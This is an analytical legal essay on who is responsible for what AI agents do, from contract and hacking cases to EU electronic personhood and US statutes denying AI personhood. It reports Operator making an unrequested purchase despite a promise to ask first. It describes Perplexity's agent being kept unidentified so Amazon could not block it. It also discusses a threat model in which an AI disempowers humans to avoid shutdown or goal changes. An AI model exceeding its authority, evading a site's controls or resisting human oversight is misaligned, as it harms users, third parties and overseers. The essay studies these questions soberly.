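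Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The court's majority looked instead to the programmer's state of mind, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. It asked whether he had known that only a mistaken person would ever accept such a price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. He had set the fallback price in case the program ran short of data, without foreseeing these trades, so the contracts stood. One of the five judges dissented and would have undone the trades, because any reasonable trader who saw what had happened would have recognised an obvious error. The judgment is final on whether Quoine broke its contract.

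The majority's approach suits the programs in that case, which were deterministic and so always produced the same output from the same input. The programmer had chosen the number 10 himself. When an AI agent built on a language model negotiates, no one chooses in advance the price it will offer, and the model's developer may never have heard of the goods. The trial judge left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would look for a party's state of mind in how the system was designed and put into operation, but left the matter to judges.

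### When the software company is the agent

A third possibility is that the company behind the software is the legal agent. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software. He got none of them, and one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in a federal court in California, and Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer. But American discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 the judge in Mobley v. Workday allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was one. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting candidates, and its software took part in the decision rather than just applying the employers'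 criteria.

The judge refused to distinguish between software and human decision-makers, because doing so could "gut" the discrimination laws. But the agent in Mobley is the company, Workday, not its software. Workday, unlike its software, fits the Restatement's definition of an agent because it has assets, can owe duties and can consent to act for an employer. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country, but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

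An appeals court took a different approach to an AI agent that shops for its user. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer. Comet's optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon. It sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not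 its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and that "whoever" refers to a person. The court held that the Assistant, whatever its present abilities, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so either the user or Perplexity had to be the one accessing Amazon's computers. It chose the user, largely because access means entering a computer system and only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers.

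This reasoning might not apply to other AI agents. Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI's computers contacted the grocery sites. A court that looked at which computers contacted the sites could find that OpenAI accessed them, although the user's experience would be much the same. Where the browser runs is a reasonable test of who accessed a computer system, but it doesn't reliably show who made a purchase.

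The parties also disagreed about autonomy. Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's because it acts autonomously and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity answered that software "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do". The egg incident shows the weakness of Perplexity's position, because the journalist never directed Operator to buy anything. Amazon's argument resembles the view of China's Supreme People's Court that greater autonomy shifts responsibility from users towards developers and providers.

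The judges kept the ruling narrow. They said that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and do not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as tort claims, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). A software industry association complained that the ruling left it very unclear when the operator of an AI agent is responsible for what the agent does, as MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what the ruling means for users, since Amazon might sue them instead if they are the ones who accessed Amazon. The court noted that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service. On 10 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place,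 according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and Everything-PR reports that the case has returned to the trial court.

### A bargain the user would have refused

Attributing an agent's actions to its user is most uncomfortable when the agent makes a valid contract that the user would never have made. Suppose a café owner in Ohio tells her AI agent to get a good price on oat milk for the summer. She usually buys 200 cartons a month. The agent negotiates with a wholesaler's sales agent and buys 6,000 nonreturnable cartons at a large discount. That is a two-and-a-half-year supply, and most of it will spoil.

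A business owner who uses a software agent to buy oat milk is probably a party to the resulting contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), the agent is her tool and its order counts as her act, even if no person at either business saw the terms. The UNCITRAL model law would give the same result.

UETA gives more protection to someone who mistypes an order than to someone whose electronic agent orders too much. Its rule on errors covers only an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the café owner had typed 6,000 instead of 600 on the wholesaler's website, and the site had given her no chance to correct it, she could have cancelled. She would have had to notify the wholesaler promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the milk, and not have used any of it. The National Conference classes an error by an electronic agent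 as a "system error" and leaves it mostly to the general law of mistake.

The law of mistake is not much help to the café owner either. In the US, a party can sometimes escape a contract because of her own mistake about a basic assumption, provided she did not bear the risk of that mistake and, usually, the other side had reason to know of it. The café owner did not know about the terms, so she had no false belief about them. She did believe that her agent would order a sensible amount, but a court could call that a bad prediction, which does not count as a mistake, or hold that she accepted the risk when she let the agent buy unsupervised.

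The café owner's best argument is that the wholesaler had reason to know of her mistake. Its records showed that she bought 200 cartons a month, and a human salesperson would have phoned her to check the order. If only software saw the order, then under the approach in Quoine the case would depend on what the software's programmer knew, and he had probably never heard of the café. It would be better to ask what the wholesaler as a company had reason to know, including from its own records. Otherwise a business could avoid being charged with knowledge of a customer's mistake by replacing its sales staff with software.

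The optional Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law fits her case more closely. It would stop the wholesaler from relying on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. She would not have to show that she held a false belief about the terms. But the first condition will become harder to meet as stories about AI agents making strange purchases spread, because users will have more reason to expect such purchases.

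The rules on authority would help her more, if the law allowed her to rely on them. An employee sent to buy the milk could not reasonably have believed that she wanted 6,000 cartons, so he would have had no actual authority to order them. The wholesaler might still argue that the employee had apparent authority, but that is doubtful for an order thirty times her usual monthly one. Without either kind of authority, she would have no contract with the wholesaler, who would have to pursue the employee instead. Under China's Opinions on AI agents, a similar question would be whether the user had left this decision to the agent.

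American courts could reach much the same result without pretending that software has authority. In contract cases, they already consider how a reasonable person would understand what the other party says and does. A judge could hold that the wholesaler was entitled to treat the agent's message as the café owner's order only if a reasonable wholesaler would have believed that she wanted the milk. This would restore part of the protection that the tool rule removes, and the wholesaler could avoid any loss by checking with her before shipping such a large order.

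A spending limit in the agent's settings would not protect her under this approach, because the wholesaler could not see it. She would do better to agree with the wholesaler in advance that a person on each side will confirm any order above a certain size. Under UETA, if she followed this procedure and the wholesaler did not, she could cancel an order that the wholesaler would have caught by following it. But if her own agent skipped the confirmation, as Operator did, she would have broken the procedure herself.

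## Electronic personhood: the European proposal and the arguments over it

The café owner's wholesaler could have sued an employee who ordered too much oat milk without authority, but it can't sue her software. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider creating a legal status of "electronic persons" for robots, which would change this. The Commission never proposed it, and the Parliament turned against the idea in 2020, but people still make most of the same arguments for and against AI personhood.

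### What the Parliament asked for

The request appears in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. The resolution defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, "independently of external control or influence". This definition describes operational autonomy, because the same recital adds that the autonomy is "of a purely technological nature" and that its degree depends on how sophisticated the designers made the robot's interaction with its environment. Without that qualification, the definition would come close to describing self-government, since an instruction from a person is surely an external influence.

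According to the next recital, the more autonomous robots are, the less they count as "simple tools in the hands of other actors", such as the manufacturer, the owner or the user. This makes being a tool a matter of degree. But operational autonomy alone is a poor reason to consider a robot less of a tool. A washing machine that runs while its owner sleeps needs far less from her than a washboard did, but it is just as much her tool. The Parliament was presumably thinking of robots that learn from experience and then do things their owners did not expect. In that case, the learning weakens the owner's control, and a robot can be autonomous without learning anything.

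Paragraph 59 asks the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" when it assesses a future law, and gives six examples. Five of them concern insurance and compensation funds. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as car owners do. A fund might pay for damage that no insurance covers. Makers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance might have limited liability. Each robot might also have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the contributors.

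The sixth example, paragraph 59(f), is a specific legal status for robots "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated ones could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament added that the status might also apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently, a criterion that a great many machines meet.

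The Parliament asked the Commission to examine an option. The Commission could refuse but had to give reasons, according to EU Reporter (2017). Under paragraph 56 of the resolution, responsibility lies with humans "at least at the present stage", and the more autonomous a robot is, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. The official commentary in China now takes a similar position on developers. Mady Delvaux, the member who drafted the resolution, told the Parliament that robots are not human beings and that nobody would equate the two, according to The Parliament Magazine.

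Many of today's AI agents might not have qualified anyway, because the resolution lists "at least a minor physical support" as one characteristic of a "smart robot". Operator, which bought the journalist's eggs, had no body, though one could argue that the server it ran on was a physical support.

### How members voted

The resolution as a whole passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the Polish edition of the official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). EU Reporter and the German broadcaster DW also give 396 to 123. The summary in the Parliament's own database, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, but those figures come from a separate vote on the word "strictly" in a recital noting that makers and owners could be strictly liable for what a robot does.

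The minutes also show how support changed from one step of the argument to the next.

| Text put to the vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional liability rules will not be enough if robots take autonomous decisions | 547 | 45 | 16 |
| More autonomous robots are less like simple tools | 452 | 131 | 30 |
| Robots' autonomy raises the question of a new legal category | 433 | 170 | 7 |
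| Amendment to delete the option of electronic persons | 285 | 313 | 20 |
| The resolution as a whole | 396 | 123 | 85 |

Nearly all members agreed that the existing rules would be inadequate, but they were almost evenly split over even considering electronic persons as a remedy. If fifteen supporters had changed sides, paragraph 59(f) would have been deleted. Members also voted separately on the words "at least at the present stage" and kept them, so a majority wanted to leave open the possibility that a robot might one day be responsible.

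### The argument behind the proposal

The resolution does not set out a single argument for electronic persons, but its recitals supply the premises for one:

1. An autonomous robot can do damage that nobody can trace to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it.
2. Traditional liability rules depend on finding such a person, so the victim goes unpaid.
3. A robot that is a legal person with assets of its own could pay the victim.

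The resolution offers some support for the second premise and some evidence against it. One recital states that traditional rules would not make it possible to identify who must pay. An earlier one states that manufacturers, operators, owners and users could be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they did nothing wrong.

### Whether autonomy breaks the chain of responsibility

Before the Parliament voted, its legal affairs committee had commissioned a study that rejected the idea of robots as legal persons. In that study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), the French law professor Nathalie Nevejans argued that a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own cannot be an autonomous actor in law. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. They thought the proposal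 overestimated even the most advanced robots and owed too much to science fiction and sensational news stories. The roboticist Alan Winfield called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist" in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017). He regretted that press reports had concentrated on personhood, because he liked much of the rest of the text, including its code of ethics for robot designers.

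The signatories' description of robots was fair in 2018, but it is less convincing now that AI agents shop, negotiate and send emails, sometimes in ways that surprise everyone involved. But being surprised by an agent's action does not by itself free someone of responsibility for it. Someone who keeps an aggressive dog can be careless without knowing whom it will bite. In the egg incident, OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask before making purchases, which suggests that the company had foreseen unwanted purchases.

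The first premise is therefore true only in some cases, and how many depends on how specifically a person has to foresee the harm. The chain usually holds if the person only has to foresee that an agent may spend money without being asked, but it often breaks if the developer has to foresee the particular mistake. The Hangzhou Internet Court was closer to the second view when it reasoned that providers cannot sufficiently foresee what their models generate.

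Nevejans's point about consciousness does not affect this argument much, since companies are not conscious either. Her stronger objection is that a company can act only because there are human beings behind it. Chesterman objects to the comparison for the same reason.

### Whether victims would go unpaid

Suppose a delivery robot in Ghent learns to save time by cutting across a cycle lane. It knocks down a cyclist, who loses €200,000 in medical costs and earnings. The maker had tested the robot properly, the delivery company that owns it had maintained it properly, and neither could have foreseen the shortcut.

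If liability depends on fault, the cyclist may get nothing, even though everybody knows whose robot it was. The second premise rests on confusing finding someone to blame with finding someone to pay. A legislature can solve the payment problem by making the delivery company liable without fault. An expert group set up by the Commission reached essentially this conclusion in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). It found that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks for which existing persons can be held responsible. Where it cannot, the group preferred imposing new duties on existing persons to creating a new category of person.

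A delivery company might reasonably complain that it is unfair to pay for harm it could not have prevented. But someone has to bear the loss, and the cyclist could have done even less to prevent it. The company also earns money from the robot, and it can buy insurance and include the premium in its prices.

The premise is more plausible for a system with no traceable owner, such as the self-funding one that Leibo and colleagues imagine. Strict liability doesn't help a victim who has nobody to sue, but a compensation fund could still pay her. EU countries already have funds that compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and the resolution proposed a similar fund for robots.

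### Whether a robot with assets would fill the gap

The expert group's best argument was that electronic personhood would either reduce what victims receive or be a formality. The group discussed a driverless car, but the argument applies equally to the robot in Ghent. If the robot itself is liable, someone has to give it assets or pay for its insurance. If the delivery company gives it €50,000, the cyclist is €150,000 short and will try to get the rest from the company, which she would have claimed against from the start without electronic personhood. If the company instead gives the robot enough to cover any likely accident, she is fully paid, but no better off than if the company had been liable and insured.

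Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, a computer scientist and two lawyers, had warned in 2017 that companies would exploit the first possibility by using robots as liability shields, leaving the risky activity to an electronic person with little money. Their historical example is the International Tin Council, an organisation with its own legal personality through which a group of states tried to control the tin market. The price collapsed in 1985 and the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states in England and lost, because their contracts were with the Council.

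Courts can sometimes ignore a company's separate personality and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Bryson and colleagues doubt this would offer much protection if robots were legal persons. Courts do it rarely, and an advanced robot might no longer have anyone directing it. Once the robot's account is empty, there is also no way to punish it that would satisfy anyone.

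The liability-shield objection is serious, but it applies to companies as well as robots. The delivery company in Ghent could already set up a subsidiary with very little money and have it own the robot. Legislatures tolerate limited liability because it encourages investment, and they restrict its abuse in particular industries by requiring insurance. They could require electronic persons to carry insurance too. That would answer Bryson and colleagues, but it would also support the expert group's point, because a compulsory policy would pay the cyclist whether or not the robot was a person.

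One practical attraction of electronic personhood is that it would give the cyclist a single defendant. If five companies built, trained, updated, rented out and operated the robot, she would otherwise have to work out which of them to sue. But a rule that the operator always pays first and recovers the money from the others would also give her a single defendant. She could use the registration number in paragraph 59 to find out where to send her claim, without the robot being a person.

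The open letter also raised the question of what kind of person a robot would be. If its legal status were modelled on a human being's, the signatories feared that the robot would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay. If its status were modelled on a company's or a trust's, a human being would still have to act for the robot, as a director or trustee does. The fear about human rights seems exaggerated. If legal personhood is a bundle, as Kurki argues, a legislature can make a robot liable without giving it a right to wages. The need for a human representative is a better objection. Someone has to receive the cyclist's claim, instruct a lawyer and decide whether to settle. An AI agent could perhaps do some of this today, but a judge also needs someone they can compel to comply if the robot ignores the judgment.

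### The Parliament's reversal in October 2020

On 20 October 2020 the Parliament adopted another resolution on liability, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the Parliament wanted rules for claims against the operators of AI systems. It no longer wanted claims against the systems themselves, because it now thought they did not need legal personality. A draft regulation attached to the resolution started from the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. In a resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day, the Parliament also argued that legal personality for AI might weaken the incentives of human creators.

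The Parliament kept at least part of the first premise of its 2017 argument, still accepting that opacity and autonomy could make it very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a harmful action to a particular human input or design decision. But it dropped the second premise, having concluded that this difficulty need not prevent compensation, because the law can make whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk liable. It thus moved from the traceability assumption to the responsible-person assumption, much as UNCITRAL later did for contracts made by software.

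The reversal was also less dramatic than the votes suggest. In 2017 the Parliament had only asked for electronic personhood to be one of the options, and it had placed responsibility on humans for the time being. Between the two votes, the 2019 elections replaced more than half of the members and the expert group published its report. The 2020 resolution also left some room for exceptions, since it described harm from AI as "nearly always" the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system.

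### An AI system as trustee

The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum had discussed many of these issues 25 years before the resolution. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), he asked whether an AI system could be a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for another person's benefit. In his scenario, a human trustee first uses a program for investment advice, then comes to follow its advice routinely as it improves. Eventually, someone setting up a trust questions why he should pay for a human trustee who might steal and who adds nothing to what the program does.

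Solum considered two objections to AI trustees. The first is that an AI could not be responsible, because it could neither compensate the beneficiaries for a mistake nor suffer punishment. Solum answered that insurance could cover the compensation, and that an insurer would charge more for an AI that made a lot of mistakes. Punishment is harder to replace, since it deters only someone who minds it. The second objection is that an AI would lack the judgement to deal with events that the terms of the trust did not cover. Solum treated this largely as a question about what AI systems can do, and they have since become far better at handling the unexpected.

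Solum's AI trustee shows that an AI legal person could work, but not that anyone needs one. A bank could be the trustee, run the same software and save the same fees, and the beneficiaries would have a claim on the bank's assets as well as its insurance. In his example, insurance protects the beneficiaries, as it would protect the cyclist in Ghent, and the AI's personhood adds very little.

Solum then turned to an AI that claims constitutional rights for itself, for instance by arguing that its owner is keeping it in involuntary servitude. He considered the objections that an AI is not human, that it lacks something essential such as a soul, consciousness or feelings, and that it ought to be property because people made it. None of them convinced him that such a claim must always fail. He thought there would be very good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right way and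 cognitive science showed that the processes behind its behaviour were relatively similar to those in a human mind.

The first of these conditions is now much weaker evidence, because language models learn from human writing and a model that describes its hopes and fears may only be imitating what people have written about theirs. The case for recognising an AI therefore depends almost entirely on the similarity of the underlying processes, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Relying on this similarity could also exclude a mind that worked differently from a human one, although Solum presented it as a good reason for recognition, not the only possible one.

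### Personhood as a device and personhood as something owed

The grounds for personhood differ in Solum's two cases. An AI trustee would be a legal person because this was convenient for the people who set up trusts and benefit from them. An AI that objected to servitude would seek personhood for its own sake, because it had interests that others ought to respect. Much of the European debate mixed up these two grounds.

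If legal personhood is a practical device, a legislature can decide whether to grant it by comparing it with the alternatives, and can abolish the status later if it doesn't work. If personhood is owed to an entity, convenience is not a sufficient reason to refuse it, just as a child's personhood doesn't depend on whether insurers would find it helpful. The two views also require different things of a robot. It can be a useful defendant without a mind, as long as it has money and someone to receive legal documents on its behalf. To be owed anything, it needs interests, which Kurki makes a condition of passive personhood.

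Paragraph 59(f) proposed electronic personhood as a legal device for making robots liable for damage, and it mentioned no rights. This is another reason the worry in the open letter about robots' dignity was misplaced. It also means that the proposal's defeat left open what people might owe to an AI with interests. The expert group carefully confined its conclusion to liability.

Some public gestures have added to the confusion. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, and the same year a district of Tokyo made an AI system a "resident". The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, notes that some commentators regarded both as publicity. Neither gesture solved a liability problem or seems to have been based on evidence that the machine had interests.

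Bryson and colleagues considered whether AI systems could be owed personhood, and argued against it. They doubted that AI systems would ever have moral rights, and argued that nobody is obliged to build ones that do, so people can avoid the problem by not building them. If the moral rights of humans and machines conflicted and were equally weighty, they thought the law should favor the humans.

This is sensible advice to a developer who knows what she is building, but it does not help if someone ignores it or creates a system with interests without realising it. The OECD accepts that an engineer may be unaware of the objectives a model has absorbed from its training data, and she may know no more about its interests. If such a system existed, people would still have to decide how to treat it, even if nobody should have built it. Full personhood might not be the right response, though. Animal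 welfare laws protect animals without giving them the same legal status as people or companies, and an AI that could suffer might need a law against cruelty more urgently than the right to own property.

### Contract and property rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that capable AI systems with their own goals should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs, because this would make humans safer. Their reason has little to do with compensation or the AI's welfare.

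Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI has no rights and humans may switch it off or change its goals whenever they like. If an AI's goals conflict with those of humans, it has a reason to disempower humans before they interfere with it. Humans who understand this have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked.

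The table uses invented numbers to show how rights are supposed to help. In each cell, the first number is what humans get and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Humans attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get a payoff of 3 by attacking and only 2 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. So they attack either way. The same reasoning applies to the AI, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

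Now suppose that the AI can own property and make contracts that courts enforce, and that trade is worth an extra 2 to each side for as long as neither attacks. If both hold back, each now gets 4, which is more than the 3 it could get by attacking, so peace is stable. Salib and Goldstein think trade would keep the peace better than a bare promise not to harm AI systems, which an AI would have little reason to believe. Contracts can start small, and each one that both sides keep makes the next more credible.

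Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, because it yields 1 instead of 0, so each side has to believe that the other will hold back. For the AI, that includes believing that human courts would enforce its contracts against humans.

The other weakness is more serious. The argument works only if trade is worth more to the AI than a successful attack. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent is 10 instead of 3, the payoff of 4 from trade no longer restrains it. Trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well, but the AI might still gain more by taking everything. An AI so capable that it hardly needs human labour is also the one people have most reason to fear. Property rights could even make an attack easier, by letting an AI with hostile goals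 buy the servers and services it would need.

Rights would therefore be most useful in an intermediate period, when AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous but still gain a lot from dealing with humans. The proposal also depends on the systems being agents in the philosophical sense, because only agents respond to these incentives. The electronic persons proposed in 2017 did not have to be agents, since a fund can pay out on behalf of a machine that has no desires.

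### Giving AI systems parts of the bundle

Because Leibo and colleagues think communities confer personhood when it is useful, they would let a legislature grant parts of the bundle to solve particular problems. For example, businesses that contract with AI agents may want an identifiable target to sanction if an agent breaches a contract. A legislature could provide this without deciding whether the agent is conscious or rational. Leibo and colleagues think digital identity technology could help keep a particular agent recognisable from one dealing to the next. They also warn that designers can make an AI seem like a person to exploit its users' social instincts.

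One difficulty with this approach is that a sanction must take away something that the target, or someone behind it, wants to keep. Confiscating an agent's account might not change how the agent behaves, and its operator could start an identical copy under a new name. A permanent identity would make that harder if customers refused to deal with unknown agents. But the pressure would then fall mainly on the operator, who would lose the value of the agent's reputation, and sanctioning the operator directly would be simpler.

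The other difficulty is moral. If communities confer personhood because it is useful, they can also withhold it for the same reason, as slaveholders did. Leibo and colleagues could answer, probably correctly, that this is how personhood has worked. But people who campaigned against slavery claimed that the existing status was wrong, not merely that a different one would solve more problems, and a theory based only on usefulness can't easily explain what they meant. The approach suits electronic persons and contracting agents much better than it would suit an AI with interests.

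The Law Commission, which also describes legal personality as a bundle, raised the "perhaps radical" option of personality for AI at the end of its paper, because many of the problems it had discussed come from the difficulty of finding a person to hold responsible. The paper makes no proposals for reform, as the Law Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* page confirms. It lists three reasons in favour:

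- Personality could fill gaps in liability.
- It could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability for their systems.
- It could encourage AI systems themselves to develop safely, because they would have liability of their own to avoid.

Among the reasons against personhood, the Law Commission mentions liability shields that protect developers from "reasonable accountability", and the complexity of letting an AI hold funds. But the shield is hard to distinguish from the encouragement to innovate, which the Commission counts in favour. In both cases a developer escapes liability it would otherwise have had, and the only difference is whether that liability was reasonable. Judging that requires a view of how much liability developers ought to bear, and anyone with such a view could write it into the liability rules directly.

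The idea that AI systems would behave more safely to avoid liability is the most novel and most doubtful of the three. It assumes that a system would want to keep its money, or would want something money can buy. If a system cares only about finishing its task, a possible claim for damages next year may not matter to it. Developers could train systems to avoid liability, but they could also train them to avoid the harm itself, which would be better for potential victims.

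According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission concluded that it is not clear that any present AI system is "sufficiently advanced to warrant being granted legal personality". It expects the option to receive more attention if the technology progresses quickly enough. Whether advancement is the right test depends on what the personality is for. How advanced AI systems are matters if the purpose is to bargain with them, and perhaps if they are to conduct their own lawsuits. It matters much less for filling gaps in liability, because a very simple robot can have a compensation fund, and an empty shell company can be a legal person. An AI's interests might not depend on how advanced it is either, since a mouse can suffer despite its limited abilities. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have already excluded AI from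 legal personhood by statute.

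## Statutes that declare AI is not a person

Idaho became the first US state to rule out electronic persons, seventeen months after the European Parliament turned against them. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Idaho and Utah forbid legal personhood for AI, while North Dakota and Tennessee only define "person" to exclude AI.

| State | What the law provides | Excluded along with AI |
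|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | The listed things "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" | "Environmental elements", nonhuman animals, inanimate objects |
| North Dakota, 2023 | "Person" in the state's code does not include the listed things | Environmental elements, animals, inanimate objects |
| Utah, 2024 | A governmental entity may neither grant legal personhood to the listed things nor recognise it in them | Ten more categories, among them bodies of water, land, plants, weather, astronomical objects and nonhuman animals |
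| Tennessee, 2026 | "Person" in the state's code does not include the listed things | Algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine" |

### Bans and definitions

Idaho's statute, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), does not specify who must refrain from granting personhood. Utah's applies to a "governmental entity", which, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), means courts, the legislature, local governments, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. The ban is weakest on the legislature, because a legislature can normally repeal what an earlier one enacted, so in practice the law mostly binds judges and officials.

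Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids both granting and recognising personhood, whereas Idaho's ban covers only granting it. The Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned a committee about an orangutan that supposedly became a person abroad and kept that status when it moved to Florida. Liebman found that an Argentine appeals court had already cancelled the status and that no agreement to preserve it existed. Idaho's ban arguably doesn't cover Nichols's example, since the animal would have arrived with its personhood already granted. If another country made an AI system a legal person and the system sued someone in Idaho, its lawyers could make the same argument, but they couldn't in Utah.

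North Dakota's law began as a bill that would have denied personhood to AI, animals and environmental elements, and also to corporations and government bodies, though another clause protected the status of existing ones. The enacted version, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, only changes the general definition of "person" in the state's code. Judges use that definition to interpret statutes. It does not obviously stop them from treating an AI system as a person under judge-made law, and a later statute could define the word differently for its own purposes.

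Tennessee also narrowed its bill. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the original also defined "life" and "natural person", but the Senate cut both definitions on 6 April 2026. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* confirms that the enacted law, Public Chapter 781, deals only with "person". The law firm Orrick dates the law from 23 April, but its summary still describes the longer version.

The scope of a ban on personhood is also unclear. Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of a person other than an individual, such as a company. Liebman reads this as denying AI the rights and obligations of either. But if any single right counted as personhood, laws that protect animals from cruelty would be in doubt, and nobody seems to think Utah meant to repeal those. During the hearings, state senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature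 could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. He was treating personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations, much as Kurki does. On that reading, Utah could make an AI system liable for damage without violating the ban, because liability is only one part of the bundle.

No court has settled the point. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) called the Utah law vague and unconstitutional, but a trial judge dismissed the case in May 2025, ruling that it was not for a court to decide.

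### Why the early laws mention rivers

AI was a minor concern in the debates over the Idaho and Utah bills. AP's *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* describes Nichols as trying to block future efforts to protect animals and natural resources by giving them legal rights. She told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained that environmentalists used personhood "as a weapon", and opponents came to the hearings to defend the Great Salt Lake.

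When a committee asked Nichols for examples of harm, her only example involving machines was a planned robot brothel in Houston. She believed its robots were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman recounts that the city council had stopped the business in 2018, before it opened. The drafting was also hasty. Nichols's first bill denied personhood to "animals", which include people, so she had to add "nonhuman" within a week. North Dakota's law still uses "an animal" without that qualifier, but this is unlikely to confuse a court because the same definition lists individuals as persons.

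Newer bills focus on AI and draw more Democratic support. By Liebman's count, Republicans in Idaho and Utah voted 162 to 5 for the two earlier laws, while Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. Tennessee's AI-only bill passed the state House 93 to 2, with more votes than Republicans could have supplied alone. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed a similar law in Kentucky (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

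### Ohio's House Bill 469

The most detailed proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, from Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican in the Ohio House. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, that produces outputs by computational methods. The definition compares the machine with a human being and doesn't mention autonomy or objectives. Rules-based logic is enough to qualify, so the definition would cover the minimax chess program that the European Commission excludes from the AI Act.

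Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, thinks it would also cover spellcheck and GPS navigation, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*. For a personhood ban, this breadth is harmless, since nobody wants to make a spellchecker a person. It matters because the same definition triggers duties and liability:

| Subject | Rule in the bill |
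|---|---|
| Mental states | AI systems are "nonsentient entities" in Ohio law, and nobody may consider them conscious or self-aware |
| Marriage | Marriage to an AI system, or between two of them, is void |
| Management | An AI system may not be an officer, director or manager of a company |
| Property | An AI system cannot own or control any, and its assets belong to whoever is responsible for its development, deployment or operation |
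| Harm | The owner or user who "directed or employed" the AI is responsible, and developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects |
| Claims against the AI itself | Void |
| Labels such as "aligned" | Do not by themselves reduce anyone's liability |

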